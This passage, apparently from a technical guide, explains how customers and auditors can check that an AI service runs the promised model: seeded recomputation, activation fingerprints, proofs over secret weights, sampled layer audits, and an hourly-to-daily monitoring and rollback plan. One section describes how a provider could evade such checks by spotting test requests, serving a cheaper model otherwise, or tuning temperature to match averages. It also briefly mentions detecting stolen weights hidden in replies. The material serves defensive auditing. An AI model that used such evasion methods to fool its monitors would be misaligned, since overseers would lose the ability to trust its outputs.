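As in the check for stolen weights hidden in replies, the checker reruns the model with the same seed. It adds each token's random number to its logit and scores the returned token by how far its total falls below the highest. For example, at temperature 1, two tokens might have logits of 2.00 and 1.90 and random numbers of 0.30 and 0.50. The totals are 2.30 and 2.40, so the server chooses the second token. A checker whose GPU rounds differently might get 2.31 and 2.39, which gives the same choice and a score of 0. If the server had returned the first token, the score would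 be 0.08. Rounding might explain that, but it can't explain the score of 1.99 that a token with a total of 0.40 would get.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The method detected compression to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting compression of only the stored intermediate results to 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On one model checked across different GPUs, the basic score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

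The checker also has to decide how much variation to accept. For one model, a widely used serving library differed from the reference about as much as 8-bit compression did. Karvonen and colleagues left that library out of their main results, so those results don't show that the test would pass every honest provider.

Providers can instead send a small fingerprint of the model's internal values with each answer. Two tokens were enough for this method to detect 4-bit compression. However, the fingerprint proves only that the provider ran the right model over the text, which a cheaper model could have written. A dishonest provider could still save money this way, because processing finished text is three to five times faster than generating it.

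Customers can't recompute a closed model's answers, so researchers are developing proofs that keep the weights secret. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that one such system would take weeks to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model. Newer designs reduce the work:

- In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider commits to a full-precision model in advance. For each audited request, it then proves how far the logits it used were from that model's.
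- *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) has the customer recompute selected blocks inside protected hardware and accept small rounding differences.
- *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) checks a sample of the model's layers and has been applied to models of up to 70 billion weights.

An auditor who checks only some layers can miss a fault in the others. If a provider alters one of 80 layers and the auditor checks eight at random, each audit has a 10% chance of catching the change. If the provider alters a layer every time, thirty independent audits would catch it at least once with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

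### How a provider could evade the checks

A provider that recognises the test requests can answer them with the tested model and use a cheaper one for everyone else. Requests for one token and repeated requests at temperature 0 are easy to recognise. A provider can also refuse such requests. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token check there.

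Tests that measure only how likely the answers are on average can also miss a changed model if its average matches the original's. Karvonen and colleagues compressed a model and adjusted its temperature until the averages matched. A test of this kind then did little better than guessing, while recomputation with a shared seed still worked.

Customers can make their tests harder to evade by drawing prompts from their ordinary traffic, using their usual settings and sending the tests from several accounts at irregular times. Those who pay for hidden reasoning also need to check how much of it they receive, which is the subject of *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026).

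### A monitoring plan

1. **Save a reference when the system passes its tests.** Choose about 25 prompts from real traffic that customers allow the team to use, and collect 100 answers to each. Record the model version, system prompt, reasoning effort and sampling settings. A provider should also record the serving software, GPU type, number format and a hash of the weight files.
2. **Run a cheap check every hour.** Use log-probabilities if the API returns them, or near-tied prompts if it doesn't. Test every region, cloud platform and type of hardware separately, because an average over all of them can hide a fault in one.
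3. **Collect a daily sample.** Ten answers of 50 tokens to each of 25 prompts come to 12,500 tokens a day. At $15 per million output tokens, this costs about $70 a year, plus the cost of the prompts. Run the two-sample test with a threshold of 0.00014, and test each week's answers together to detect smaller changes.
4. **Confirm an alarm with fresh answers.** If it persists, rerun the graded tests to find out whether the change matters. Investigate clusters of user complaints even without an alarm, and keep request identifiers so that engineers can trace each complaint to a server.
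5. **Decide in advance when to roll back.** Do so if the failure rate's upper bound exceeds the limit set for release, or immediately if the service takes a prohibited action. Providers should release changes gradually and keep the previous version ready. Customers should use a fixed model version where possible and test a fallback. The travel company could also stop its assistant from changing bookings until the tests pass again.
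6. **Rerun the tests that fit the change.** Save a new reference only after the changed system has passed them.

| Change | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|
| New weights or fine-tuning | All failure-rate, attack and training-data tests |
| Compression or a new number format | Recomputation against the original, and graded tests with long answers |
| New accelerator, compiler or token-selection code | Recomputation at several batch sizes, and a search for unexpected characters |
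| Routing or load balancing | Short and long prompts through every customer route |
| System prompt, reasoning effort or conversation history | Failure-rate and attack tests in the finished product, including resumed sessions |
| Cache or gateway | The two-account test for shared text |
| Suspected memory corruption | A hash of the loaded weights, and recomputation on another machine in case the fault is in the software |
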